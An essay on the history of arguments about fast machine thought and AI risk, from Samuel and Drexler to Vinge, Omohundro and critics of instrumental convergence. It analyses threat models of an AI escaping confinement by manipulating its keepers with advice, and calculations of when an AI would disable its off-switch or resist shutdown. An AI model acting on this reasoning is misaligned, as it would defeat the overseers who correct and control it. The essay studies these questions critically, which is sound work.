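The argument from superiority fails if no maker can produce a better mind than their own. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program could beat him, held roughly this view. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports Samuel's explanation that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed. In a few seconds it made a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would have taken a person years. Samuel did not count this as superiority. He thought teaching a machine to be intelligent required a higher order of understanding than the machine would have, so people would necessarily remain superior.

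In effect, Samuel granted that machines would become faster than people but denied that they would become better. I think Turing had already given the right answer in *Can Digital Computers Think?*. A seed grows even if the person who planted it doesn't understand germination, and people can likewise give a machine instructions without knowing what will come of them. Samuel's program is an example, because it adjusted its own scoring as it gained experience. Evolution is a more extreme example, since it produced human minds without understanding anything.

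The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop, or to suppose that people could always compete with them "in wit and wisdom". Nothing obvious about the human level makes it a natural ceiling, but this doesn't show that machines will pass it in every respect. People might be able to build machines that match their own intelligence but not machines that exceed it.

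Samuel allowed one exception, a machine as complex as a brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added that, by others' estimates, the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at five cents a brain cell and one cent a connection. That figure is wrong by his own numbers, since ten billion cells with an average of 100 connections each would cost about $10 billion. Even with 10,000 connections each, the total would be only about $1 trillion.

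Burck also remarked that if computers ever surpass human brainpower in general, their judgments will be superior too, and there will be no point in worrying about people who leave important decisions to them. That would follow if better thinking brought better aims, but according to the orthogonality thesis it need not. A brilliant person can, for example, use excellent judgment to embezzle money.

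### Gorillas

Later writers kept the comparison with animals but disagreed about how to feel about it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), expected intelligent machines to displace people and welcomed the prospect. As his title suggests, he thought of them as humanity's offspring. To someone who shares that view, being overtaken by machines is no more tragic than being outlived by one's children, but to others it may be the worst thing that could happen. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what is worth preserving.

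The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), gave the worry its best-known modern name, the gorilla problem. The fate of gorillas now depends largely on human decisions, and Russell asks how people could keep their own position alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. They seem to count speed as part of a machine's superiority, since the book's online supplement estimates machine speed when discussing how smart a superintelligence could get. Such superiority would lead to extinction only if the machine's aims also conflicted with human survival.

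The comparison with gorillas offers very little evidence about whether speed in particular is dangerous. People don't owe their position to quicker nerves. A fly escapes a person's hand because it reacts faster, but that speed hasn't given flies power over people.

People do have an advantage of pace over other animals, but it is the one Butler noticed, that people can invent things faster than animals can evolve. Hunters could improve a spear in an afternoon, while their prey needed many generations to evolve a defence. In this sense the animals had a control lag that they could never make up. A machine could put people in a similar position if it invented things much faster than they do, but the comparison gives no reason to fear a machine that only adds up numbers quickly.

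#### Brains, numbers and culture

Individual brainpower also does not fully explain human dominance. An unarmed person who had never learned anything from anyone else would be no match for a gorilla. People with brains much like ours lived for some 300,000 years, mostly as scattered hunters and gatherers, before they farmed, built cities and came to control most of the land. Over the last few thousand years, their numbers, tools and shared knowledge changed far more than their brains did.

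The AI researcher François Chollet emphasises this point in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that most intelligence resides in culture, not in individuals. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found the article profoundly annoying, particularly its appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no method beats brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem. Aaronson considers the theorem useless for finding the limits of AI. If it ruled out superior intelligence, it would also rule out people being more intelligent than gorillas, since people are no better than gorillas at random problems. Chollet's argument about culture is much stronger than his appeal to the theorem.

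Conquests of people by other people are evidence for this view. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck quotes, said that if machines really thought as men do, there would be "no more reason to fear them than to fear men". This is less comforting than it sounds, because European empires used ships, guns and organisation, helped by disease, to subdue peoples whose minds were just as good as theirs. Since domination doesn't require better thinking, a machine could be dangerous without it, and one that had only better thinking might lack what made the conquerors dangerous.

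Defenders have two good replies. First, gorillas had as much time as people to build up a culture of this kind and did not, so individual ability must have mattered at some point. Second, machines wouldn't have to start from nothing. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and can run many copies of a model at once, so a machine may acquire culture and numbers almost immediately. I think these replies show that the missing advantages could come quickly. They also change the argument, because the danger now comes from better thinking together with numbers, knowledge and tools, some of which people can supply or withhold.

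#### Who made whom

People can design machines, choose their goals, test them before release and keep the ability to shut them down. Gorillas had no such control over human ancestors, and this is the most important difference between the two cases.

Defenders of the argument can answer, with Turing, that people who don't understand what they are growing have only partial control over how it turns out, and, with Wiener, that people who depend on a machine's advice may not want to switch it off. These answers show that designers can fail, but not that they must. People bred dogs to be friendly, but the breeders were cleverer than the dogs. Parents sometimes raise children who are cleverer than they are, usually without coming to harm, but the difference in ability is small and parents and children tend to care about each other to begin with. History contains no clear case in which one party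 shaped another that was much more intelligent, so we can't tell from history whether the attempt would work.

#### What happens to the less intelligent

Gorillas are in danger mainly because people hunt them, clear their forests and bring them diseases. A logger may have no opinion about gorillas. The harm comes from competition for the same land, which intelligence lets people win. Some people object that machines have no drive to dominate anyone, but this kind of harm does not require one.

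Rats, one of Turing's examples, have done much better than gorillas. People are far more intelligent than rats and have tried for centuries to get rid of them, but rats still live in nearly every city on earth because they breed quickly, hide well and eat what people leave behind. Superior intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee control over everything less intelligent. This is limited comfort for people, who are more like gorillas than rats in that they are large, breed slowly and need a lot of land.

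People might also have clever machines to help them. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) argues that agency, computational speed and original imagination are separate capacities. A machine that acts for itself need not be very fast or imaginative, and nothing can be a million times more of an agent than a person. If machines without agency can supply the speed and imagination, people can use them as readily as a rebellious machine can, so it has no natural advantage. This is close to the view in *Erewhon* that machines are extra limbs.

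People could have fast machines too, which is a good reply to anyone who assumes that only the enemy would have them. But people would have to direct their machines at human speed, while a rebel machine could direct its own at machine speed. If people avoid the delay by letting their machines act freely, they are in the position of Wiener's Roman, relying on one clever slave to protect them from another. Mountain gorillas are in a similar position. Their numbers have grown since the 1980s because some people guard them against other people, and the gorillas have no say in how long the guards will stay.

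## Drexler and Vinge on fast machine thought in the 1980s and after

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gave much of his attention to the danger that a machine that always obeys its owner can pose to everyone else. Most of the writers above worried instead that a machine would escape its owner's control. The book is mainly about nanotechnology, the building of objects molecule by molecule. Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, and he expected thinking machines to do much of the designing.

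### Engineers a million times faster

Drexler distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. Only social AI has to hold a convincing conversation. A machine could be hopeless at conversation and still design better engines than any person, so talking to it would be a poor way to judge how much it could change the world.

Drexler estimated the speed of an artificial mind by comparing parts of the brain with electronic ones. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, responds in up to a hundredth of a second, and experimental electronic switches were already a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals about a million times faster. Drexler used the smaller ratio, because signals have to cross a brain-like device before it can finish a thought, and concluded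 that such a device would think about a million times faster than a brain. He called the comparison crude because a synapse, unlike a simple switch, also changes as the brain learns.

This argument is more careful than comparing a processor's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate, but it applies only to hardware built like a brain, with an electronic part in place of each synapse. Language models run on chips of a different design, and none of the models in the speed table above comes near a factor of a million.

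Drexler then wrote that if the leading power ran automated engineers at a million times human speed for a year, it could build defences based on a million years' worth of engineering advance. That treats a year of thought as a year of progress, although engineers also learn by building things and watching them fail. His forecast therefore depends on assemblers as well as fast minds, because without assemblers a state with fast engineers would mostly have untested designs.

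Twenty years later, in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he reported that computer power had grown 10,000-fold but that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence would still require new ideas. Faster hardware alone had not produced the thinking machines he expected over those two decades. He also no longer saw any need for tiny self-copying assemblers, and instead described desktop factories that would make their own weight in products within hours.

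Critics mostly disputed Drexler's claims about molecular manufacturing rather than his claims about machine thought. Minsky's foreword praised the book as technically sound, but he was hardly neutral, having chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) compared the book to a manifesto and called the movement around it a cult. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, later declared molecular manufacturing impossible, and he and Drexler argued about it in print in 2003. If Smalley was right, Drexler's timetable fails, but an owner of fast minds could still have them work on software, finance or ordinary weapons.

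### An obedient machine and its owner

Drexler called replicating assemblers and thinking machines "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". He reasoned that machines were improving faster than living things and would probably surpass them within a few decades. Butler had made the same argument without giving a date. Yet Drexler denied that these technologies were inherently destructive, and his writing on strategy was mostly about governments.

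Drexler compared assemblers and advanced AI with nuclear weapons, which can destroy armies and spread terror but can't directly occupy territory or rule people. A population can resist a nuclear power by refusing to cooperate. Drexler thought that resistance would fail against a state with the new technologies, because the state could seize and rule even a "nation of Gandhis", or exterminate it. He also warned that totalitarian governments that needed neither workers nor soldiers might discard most of their own people.

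Obedient machines make this danger worse because they free a dictator from relying on people who might disobey, as Mumford had noticed about automation. The machines don't have to be fast to do this, or better than people at anything except obeying.

Suppose the honest bookkeeper works for a swindler and follows his instructions without asking what they are for. If she works 10,000 times faster, he can swindle far more people. Her speed multiplies the danger *D*, but *D* comes from her employer, because the same speed-up would do no harm of this kind if he were honest.

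Competition between owners can make speed dangerous even if none of them wants to hurt anyone. Drexler observed that a country could once be several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, whereas with advanced AI or fast replicators "a lag of a single day could be fatal". His own figures imply that even less than a day could be enough. If two countries' machines have the same speed-up *s*, the one that starts *L* days later is *s* × *L* days of engineering behind. If "several years" means five, a country is that far behind when it starts 61 days late at a speed-up of 30, one day late at about 1,800, 4.4 hours late at 10,000, or less than three minutes late at a million.

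Drexler thought even a perfect balance would be unstable. He compared it to two equally strong gunmen facing each other with weapons drawn, where whoever shoots first can remove the threat. When lags are short, a government that can't find out in time whether its rival has pulled ahead may attack because it is afraid to wait. This could happen even if both governments prefer peace and both sets of machines do exactly as they are told. In this case speed adds danger of its own, because it gives people too little time to learn that they are safe.

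Drexler thought fear of fast machines could start before anyone had built one. He expected the Soviet leadership to hear of any large secret project in the West, suspect a decisive weapon, and perhaps attack while it still could.

A short lag matters more when each side can turn designs into equipment quickly. If every new weapon takes two years to build, a rival who is a day behind in thinking has plenty of time to catch up. Drexler could treat a one-day lag as fatal because he assumed assemblers would build weapons almost as fast as machines could design them.

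### Drexler's safeguards

Drexler's remedies are mostly political. He rejected bans on research, because a ban in one country would only hand the lead to another, possibly a more repressive one. A worldwide ban would need a clear line between permitted and forbidden work, but ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, and each step brings medical, military or economic benefits. It would also need inspectors, who can limit a secret nuclear force because reactors and weapons systems are fairly large. Drexler doubted that anyone could tell whether a laboratory, or a hacker in a basement, was about to make a breakthrough in software. He was right that software is easy to hide, but the largest AI models now need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

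Drexler wanted activists to press for carefully chosen delays, so that defences could be ready before the threats arrived. He argued that the democracies should stay far enough ahead to be cautious, since a leader who fears losing the race may panic. In the meantime, they could keep assemblers in sealed laboratories, build only assemblers with limited abilities, and keep the details of the first ones secret. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, *Engines of Creation* contains the first discussion of safeguards for such machines at the molecular scale.

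Drexler proposed using the time gained to develop what he called active shields, automatic systems that protect people without threatening anyone. One of his examples was a group of satellites that would fire only on a massive flight of missiles and couldn't tell which side had launched them. No general would command the satellites from day to day, so none could use them to attack or to blockade space.

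The satellites' design deliberately takes control away from people, because Drexler was more afraid of what an owner might order than of what the machine might do. Wiener had been more afraid of the machine. If the designers define a "massive flight" badly, nobody will be able to correct the definition during an attack.

Drexler argued that fast machine thought would also help defenders. The shields would draw on the same million years of engineering as the weapons, and the leading power would have them first. AI systems could also control other AI systems, much as some institutions already control others. He noted that immune systems hold off germs and police forces hold off criminals, even though much the same process shaped both sides in each case. These examples make successful defence plausible, but people still die of infections, and a single failure might be disastrous if the attacker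 were a replicator or a superhuman mind.

The bigger difficulty is that a power able to shield everyone could probably also rule everyone. Drexler admitted such a power would be the greatest concentration of power in history. He relied on familiar protections such as representative government, free speech and the rule of law. He argued that democratic governments could already destroy continents and imprison their citizens, and that people live with this because those governments are fairly tame and stable. He thought democracies suffered "more from sloth and incompetence than from evil".

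Drexler also worried about slow judgment. He saw little hope of slowing technology much, so he wanted to speed up foresight. He borrowed the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's idea of a "fact forum", in which opposing experts argue before a technical panel acceptable to both sides. The experts would exchange arguments by mail, meetings and electronic messages instead of waiting months for a journal to print each reply. Settling in a month what now takes a year would make judgment twelve times faster, a real improvement but a tiny one compared with a millionfold increase in the speed of engineering.

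### A prisoner with slow keepers

Vinge reached a gloomier conclusion. He had brought the idea to a wide audience in January 1983 in a one-page column for *Omni*, where he called the creation of the first ultraintelligent machine "the Singularity" (History of Information, *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*). Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the Singularity as a point where existing models of the future stop working, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

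Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the rise of humankind. He thought people solve problems faster than evolution does because they can try things out in their heads. He expected a machine that ran such trials much faster to leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

Vinge also expected machine minds to be fast from the start. He thought finding the right software would take many failed attempts, and that hardware would keep improving in the meantime. Although programmers could in principle run a human-level mind slowly on weak hardware, computers would be substantially more powerful than brains by the time someone found the right program. On this view, people would get no practice with slow artificial minds before they had to deal with fast ones.

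Drexler had argued that people could keep superhuman machines under rules or in physical confinement, and examine their results before using them. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the prisoners, given some years of their own time, could produce "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

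At that ratio, a master who takes five minutes to read a message and answer it keeps the prisoner waiting for nine and a half years. A ten-word sentence, spoken at the pace of a lecture, lasts about six weeks for the prisoner. Critch's slow-motion videos let viewers see people somewhat as such a prisoner would, though ordinary slow-motion film slows motion by far less than a factor of a million. The videos make the gap easy to feel, but they don't show whether the prisoner would get out, which depends on several things besides speed.

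Vinge's argument assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. He doesn't have to defend this assumption because he asks readers to imagine themselves in the house. A machine might not want to leave, or might want to only because leaving would help it do something else.

The prisoner also needs information to learn from. Thinking faster gives it more time to think between messages but doesn't bring more messages. If the masters write once a day, the prisoner gets 21 messages in three weeks, however fast it thinks. At a million times ordinary speed, it has the equivalent of about 2,700 years to study each one. It may well notice every careless hint, but it can't work out a fact that none of its information bears on.

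The prisoner must also be able to affect the outside world. Vinge's prisoner does this through masters who follow its advice. The magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), leaves out the masters' part in the escape and has the prisoner come up with "a way to escape". The omission matters because masters who ignored all advice would be much harder to fool, though they would also have no reason to keep the machine. Human prisoners serving long sentences have years to plan and can watch their guards every day, yet they rarely talk their way out, partly because guards don't rely on prisoners for advice.

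Under all these conditions, a prisoner that thinks at human speed might escape too, but a fast one can put centuries of preparation into a message that its masters check in an afternoon. Although that imbalance is real, "little doubt" is too strong for an argument that depends on so many conditions.

The machine's masters could reduce its speed advantage by switching it off between questions, an option Vinge doesn't discuss. If they ran it for one second a week and spent the rest of the week studying its answer, the machine would have 11.6 days of thought for every seven of theirs, and its advantage would fall from a factor of a million to about 1.7. This would work well against a mind that is only fast, but less well against one that is also cleverer than the people who check its answers.

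It would also be a competitive disadvantage, because a competitor who left the same machine running all week would get about 600,000 times as much thought from it. Vinge made a similar objection to building rules into a machine, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models. He thought the economic and military advantages would keep the work going even if every government feared the outcome. His claim that confinement is impractical therefore rests on rivalry between people as well as on the machine's speed, which puts him closer to Drexler than his reply suggests.

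### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge described the prisoner in the house as having "weak superhumanity" and expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner. Elsewhere in the essay, he claimed that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and the prisoner would live through 3,000 years in 26 hours. Neither limit protects the masters much, because the prisoner could do ten years of planning in just over five minutes of outside time.

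Vinge argued that strong superhumanity would take more than faster thinking, and illustrated this with a dog's mind run at very high speed. He found strongly superhuman minds hard to describe precisely, but he expected them to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit a problem. Some of this would count as collective superintelligence in Bostrom's scheme.

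Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, a human-level mind that runs faster, and that people would make better guesses about the future by thinking about the strong kind, a mind that is also better. He believed speed alone could let a machine escape confinement, but he considered speed the less important part of what was coming. These views are consistent, because a fast human-level mind might be enough to end human control, while a better mind would determine what the world looked like afterwards.

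Vinge was not sure that a machine would be the worst candidate for such power. He also considered amplifying human intelligence through networks and closer links between people and computers, and had hoped to find this clearly safer than AI. One of his reviewers pointed out that it could create a sinister elite. Vinge added that people evolved to see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be much kinder. If he was right, speeding up a copied person could be riskier than speeding up a machine that had never had to fight for food or rank.

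### Fast services in place of a fast mind

Drexler later moved away from picturing advanced AI as a single powerful mind that people have to contain. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people had first imagined advanced AI by extrapolating from human thought, because the AI of the time was too rudimentary to learn from. Now they could be guided by many real systems, some of them better than people at particular tasks. He developed the argument in a 2019 report of the same title. He calls the approach Comprehensive AI Services, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*.

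In this approach, superhuman ability is spread across many systems, each doing a limited job such as translating a text or designing a part. One of these jobs is developing new AI systems, so AI could speed up its own development without any single machine rewriting itself or planning for its future. The idea builds on the 1986 concept of technical AI, which could design an engine without resembling a person.

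If developers build AI as a collection of services, no part of the system need want to escape, as the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment does. But developers may not build it this way, since customers also want assistants that pursue long projects on their own. Drexler's earlier worry about owners also remains. A government that gets a million years of engineering from a collection of services has much the same power as one that gets it from a single mind. It can use that power to conquer its neighbours even if none of the services has any aims beyond its task.

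## The view that a machine without aims of its own is harmless at any speed

Drexler proposed building AI out of services that have no aims beyond their tasks. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as a warning, thought this was already true of every computer. Wiener's article appeared in *Science* in May 1960, and Samuel replied there in September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

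Samuel argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's. The programmer specifies some of them in advance, and the machine derives the rest, the "subsidiary intentions", from these by following rules that the programmer also wrote. In his view, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in. He thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as their machines.

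According to Burck, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that people are exactly as determinate as computers, since genes program them at birth and experience programs them afterwards. If they were right, a machine's mechanical origin doesn't rule out a will, because human wills have a mechanical origin too.

Samuel's remark about genies also missed part of what worried Wiener. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an essay Wiener drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the paper never ran. Wiener cited the old fables about genies in bottles and predicted that machines would do what people ask, not what they ought to ask. Such a genie has no will of its own, but it can still do harm by granting a badly chosen wish exactly as spoken. Samuel and Wiener agreed that a machine's instructions come from people, but disagreed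 about how reassuring that is.

### A million times faster, and still no will

Samuel held this position for more than twenty years. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In early 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, an article Wiener had written in the early 1950s. Several drafts of Samuel's comments survive.

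Samuel (1981) wrote that the computer was a million times faster than the brain and much more reliable. He added that much of the brain's complexity serves purposes a computer doesn't have, such as growing, surviving the loss of cells and running a body. He expected that these developments would have made Wiener more alarmed, but he thought Wiener's followers were doing civilisation a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

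The drafts that contain his best-known verdict mention the growth in speed but not the million-fold figure. A day earlier, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) had listed speed among the startling developments that Wiener could not have foreseen, but still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He also quoted Wiener's earlier writing against his later views. In the article under review, Wiener had said that the danger from machines was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel commented that computers had become more complex since then, but that the conclusion was still valid.

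Samuel denied more clearly than any other early writer that speed matters. Drexler and Vinge also believed that machines would think about a million times faster than people, and this alarmed them. Samuel accepted the same factor but was not alarmed, because his view that machines were harmless had never depended on their being slow. In the notation used earlier, he took *D*, the danger of the machine at human speed, to be zero apart from any danger its users bring to it, so multiplying *D* by a million still gives zero.

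His evidence did not justify his confidence. Two decades had passed without a disaster of the kind Wiener feared, but the machines of that period did arithmetic, kept records and played games. None chose its own methods over a long project. Their record shows that fast calculators are safe, which hardly anyone had doubted.

Samuel's exception for malfunctions also deserves more weight than he gave it. The honest bookkeeper who paid every supplier twice meant no harm, but her speed made the mistake far more expensive. Samuel could rightly reply that the programmer is to blame for a machine's mistakes, but the employer has still lost the money. He tended to infer that a machine without a will poses no danger, when such a machine can still do harm by mistake.

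### Safeguards that engineers build in

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov was similarly unworried, but for a different reason. Roger Clarke, who studied Asimov's robot stories for lessons for engineers, quotes Asimov's explanation of how they began. Asimov had grown tired of the many stories from the 1920s and 1930s in which a robot destroyed its creator. From 1940 he wrote about robots that were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers", a phrase from 1964 quoted in *A Question of Responsibility*.

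Asimov argued that people already make dangerous things safe to use. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he said that a robot, like any other machine, should meet safety standards. In his stories, the standards are three laws built into every robot's brain. A robot may not injure a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

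Samuel relied on machines having no aims, whereas Asimov's robots have aims chosen by their makers. Asimov's view is easier to defend for a machine that acts on its own, because no one has to show that the machine lacks a will, but it depends on the makers writing the safeguards correctly.

Asimov's robot stories are mostly about how hard it is to make robots safe by giving them rules. Clarke observes in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that the laws were mainly a literary device, with enough ambiguity and inconsistency to supply conflicts for many stories. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch some selenium from a dangerous pool. The robot is an expensive model with an unusually strong instinct to protect itself, so it walks towards the pool until the danger balances the order, then circles at that distance while the men run short of time. The robot is working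 as designed, and one that thought a million times faster would have circled the pool too.

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) bears more directly on whether safeguards are enough. In Asimov's story, machines that obey the first law plan the world's economy, and nobody can check them any longer. Because people would suffer if the planning stopped, the machines conclude that they must preserve themselves first, and they quietly reduce their opponents' influence. The characters welcome this, but it is also a case of a machine with a benevolent aim acquiring a reason to stay in charge, and the later reply to Samuel relies on such cases.

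This is fiction, and it shows only that a writer could imagine such a failure. But anyone who cites Asimov for the view that engineers can simply build safety in should know that he spent decades writing stories in which built-in safeguards didn't prevent trouble.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave Samuel's view its most popular modern form. In a 2015 essay on thinking machines for the website Edge, and again in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he described intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal that comes from somewhere else. People compete for rank because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Pinker thinks that those who fear a machine takeover mistakenly assume that any intelligent machine would share this "alpha-male" psychology, though its engineers would have no reason to build it in.

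In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern machine learning, defended this view with an argument from biology. Animals had to survive in order to reproduce, so evolution gave them a survival instinct and, in social species, a wish to dominate others. Intelligence was a tool, like horns, and did not create the wish to dominate. Zador and LeCun argued that AI has neither the instinct nor the wish because it never had to evolve in that way.

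This is a good objection to the comparison with gorillas. Cleverness alone is no reason to expect a machine to seek conquest, and neither is speed, because making a mind with no ambition faster doesn't give it ambition.

Pinker also objects to the usual horror story, in which a machine told to make paperclips or cure a disease wrecks the world in the process. He says the story requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without a test, and a machine clever enough to rearrange the world but unable to understand what its makers meant. His objection about the engineers is fair up to a point, though competent firms do release products with faults that their tests missed. His objection about the machine confuses understanding what someone wants with wanting it too. An embezzler, for example, understands what his employer wants but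 doesn't want it himself.

### How a harmless aim can lead to harm

The standard reply to all these writers is that machines could be dangerous even though they have no lust for power. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the core of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only aim is to play good chess. He argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, because it couldn't win games while off, and would try to get more computing power to improve its play.

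Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which stated the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. He used "intelligence" roughly as Pinker does, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He listed the means that he expected to be useful for many different aims: self-preservation, keeping one's present aims, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Keeping one's present aims is the least obvious of these. A machine that aims to win at chess will win fewer chess games if someone changes its aim to winning at draughts, so the change would work against its present aim.

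With the missing steps put in, the reply runs as follows:

1. A machine can have an aim, in the sense that it picks actions for their expected effect on some result, without having feelings or instincts.
2. Skill at reaching aims doesn't settle which aims a machine has (the orthogonality thesis).
3. For most aims, staying in operation, keeping the aim and gaining resources make success more likely (instrumental convergence).
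4. A skilled enough machine will recognise this and act on it, unless its other aims or its circumstances give it a better reason not to.
5. People can't yet be sure of giving a machine aims that supply such a reason.
6. A machine that is able enough can get its way when people object.

On this argument, a capable machine may do great harm in pursuing an aim that looked harmless. Pinker's definition of intelligence does not rebut the argument, which uses the same definition. Samuel's account of intentions does not rebut it either. When Omohundro's robot protects its power supply, it has what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, derived from the aim its programmer gave it. Samuel allowed for such intentions but seems to have assumed that they would be as harmless as the aims they came from.

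On the fifth step, Samuel's case was stronger in his day than it would be now. He expected programs to modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but insisted that people would first have to show them how, and that control would grow with understanding. Developers of today's language models adjust billions of numbers until the model's output fits a large body of text and scores well in training, rather than writing rules of conduct for it to execute. They then test the model to find out how it behaves.

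#### Where speed comes into it

Speed is not part of the first three steps, and it matters to the last only as one kind of ability among several. On this reply, a machine would be dangerous if it had the wrong aim and enough skill to act on it, even if it were slow. A fast machine with no aims, or with too little skill to act on them, would not be dangerous.

A small calculation shows how speed affects a machine's motive to resist being switched off. Russell's version of the chess robot fetches coffee, which it can't do if someone has switched it off. Suppose a finished job is worth 1 to the machine and an unfinished job 0, *p* is the probability that someone switches it off before it finishes, and *c* is the value it loses by disabling the switch. Its expected value is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *c* if it doesn't, so it disables the switch when *p* is greater than *c*.

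If a machine has a job that takes ten hours, and in each hour there is a 1% chance that someone turns it off, the chance *p* that it is turned off before it finishes is about 9.6%. Interfering with the switch is then worthwhile if doing so sacrifices less than 9.6% of the value of finishing the job. At 10,000 times the speed, the job takes 3.6 seconds and *p* falls to about 0.001%. The machine has almost no reason to interfere, because it will almost certainly finish before anyone reaches the switch. A faster machine therefore has less reason to resist being turned off, provided its job has an end.

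By contrast, a machine with an open-ended aim loses more from each interruption the faster it thinks, even though speed gives it no new aim. If it is meant to prove as many theorems as it can, an hour switched off means an hour of lost output, and a machine running 10,000 times as fast loses 10,000 times as many theorems in that hour.

Russell and LeCun argued about the coffee robot online after *Don't Fear the Terminator* appeared. Russell said that the goal of fetching the coffee is enough to make the robot disable the switch, even without a survival instinct. LeCun answered that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine an open-ended aim without including terms to prevent such behaviour, and that designers could add more terms whenever something went wrong. He is right in the calculation, where a penalty above 1 for interfering makes the coffee robot always leave the switch alone.

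But a fixed penalty that is large enough for a slow machine may be too small for a fast one. Suppose the theorem-prover loses the equivalent of 1,000 hours of human-speed work if it interferes. At human speed, an hour's interruption loses it only one hour of work, so it does better to accept the interruption. At 10,000 times that speed, the same interruption loses it the equivalent of 10,000 hours, so it does better to interfere. A designer who foresees this can raise the penalty or rank the rule above every other aim, as Asimov's laws are supposed to be. LeCun's plan to add terms later also assumes that the machine will let people add them, and Bostrom's point about keeping one's aims is a reason to doubt that.

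### How much instrumental convergence predicts

The philosophers Thorstad and Gallow have attacked the third and fourth steps of the argument. David Thorstad objects that its defenders show only that resources would help with most aims. To predict a catastrophe, they must also show that machines will actually pursue resources, and far enough to disempower humanity. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as most people don't rob banks even though money helps with nearly everything they want.

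In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad examined mathematical arguments that machines will seek power. The best known is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), where Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain simplified worlds, most possible aims make it best to keep one's options open, which usually includes not being shut down. Thorstad argues that such results don't establish that the machines people build will seek power in any sense that should frighten anyone. One reason for doubt is that "most possible aims" counts every aim a machine could conceivably have, and developers don't choose among these at random.

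In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that a machine's desires are chosen at random, and found that less follows than Bostrom had claimed. Such a machine would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. Gallow found no comparable tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the whole argument gives at best weak support to a forecast of catastrophe.

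A simple case shows why a machine tends to prefer actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can go left, to one fixed ending, or right, where it can choose among nine others, and the value it places on each of the ten is set by lottery. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of them, so it goes right nine times in ten. If each side had a single ending, it would go right half the time. Letting people switch it off is rather like going left, so the example gives some reason to expect the machine to avoid it. But going right has no drawbacks in this example, and the calculation doesn't show how many such machines would still go right if they had to fight someone to do so.

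Christian Tarsney gives what may be the fairest answer in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He accepts that instrumental convergence has some truth to it but often predicts little, because we can't always tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. He argues that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. In the bank robber example, most people leave banks alone partly because robbers tend to get caught, and a machine that could expect to succeed would lack that reason. People also have other reasons, such as thinking that robbery is wrong, and whether a machine would have those depends on its training.

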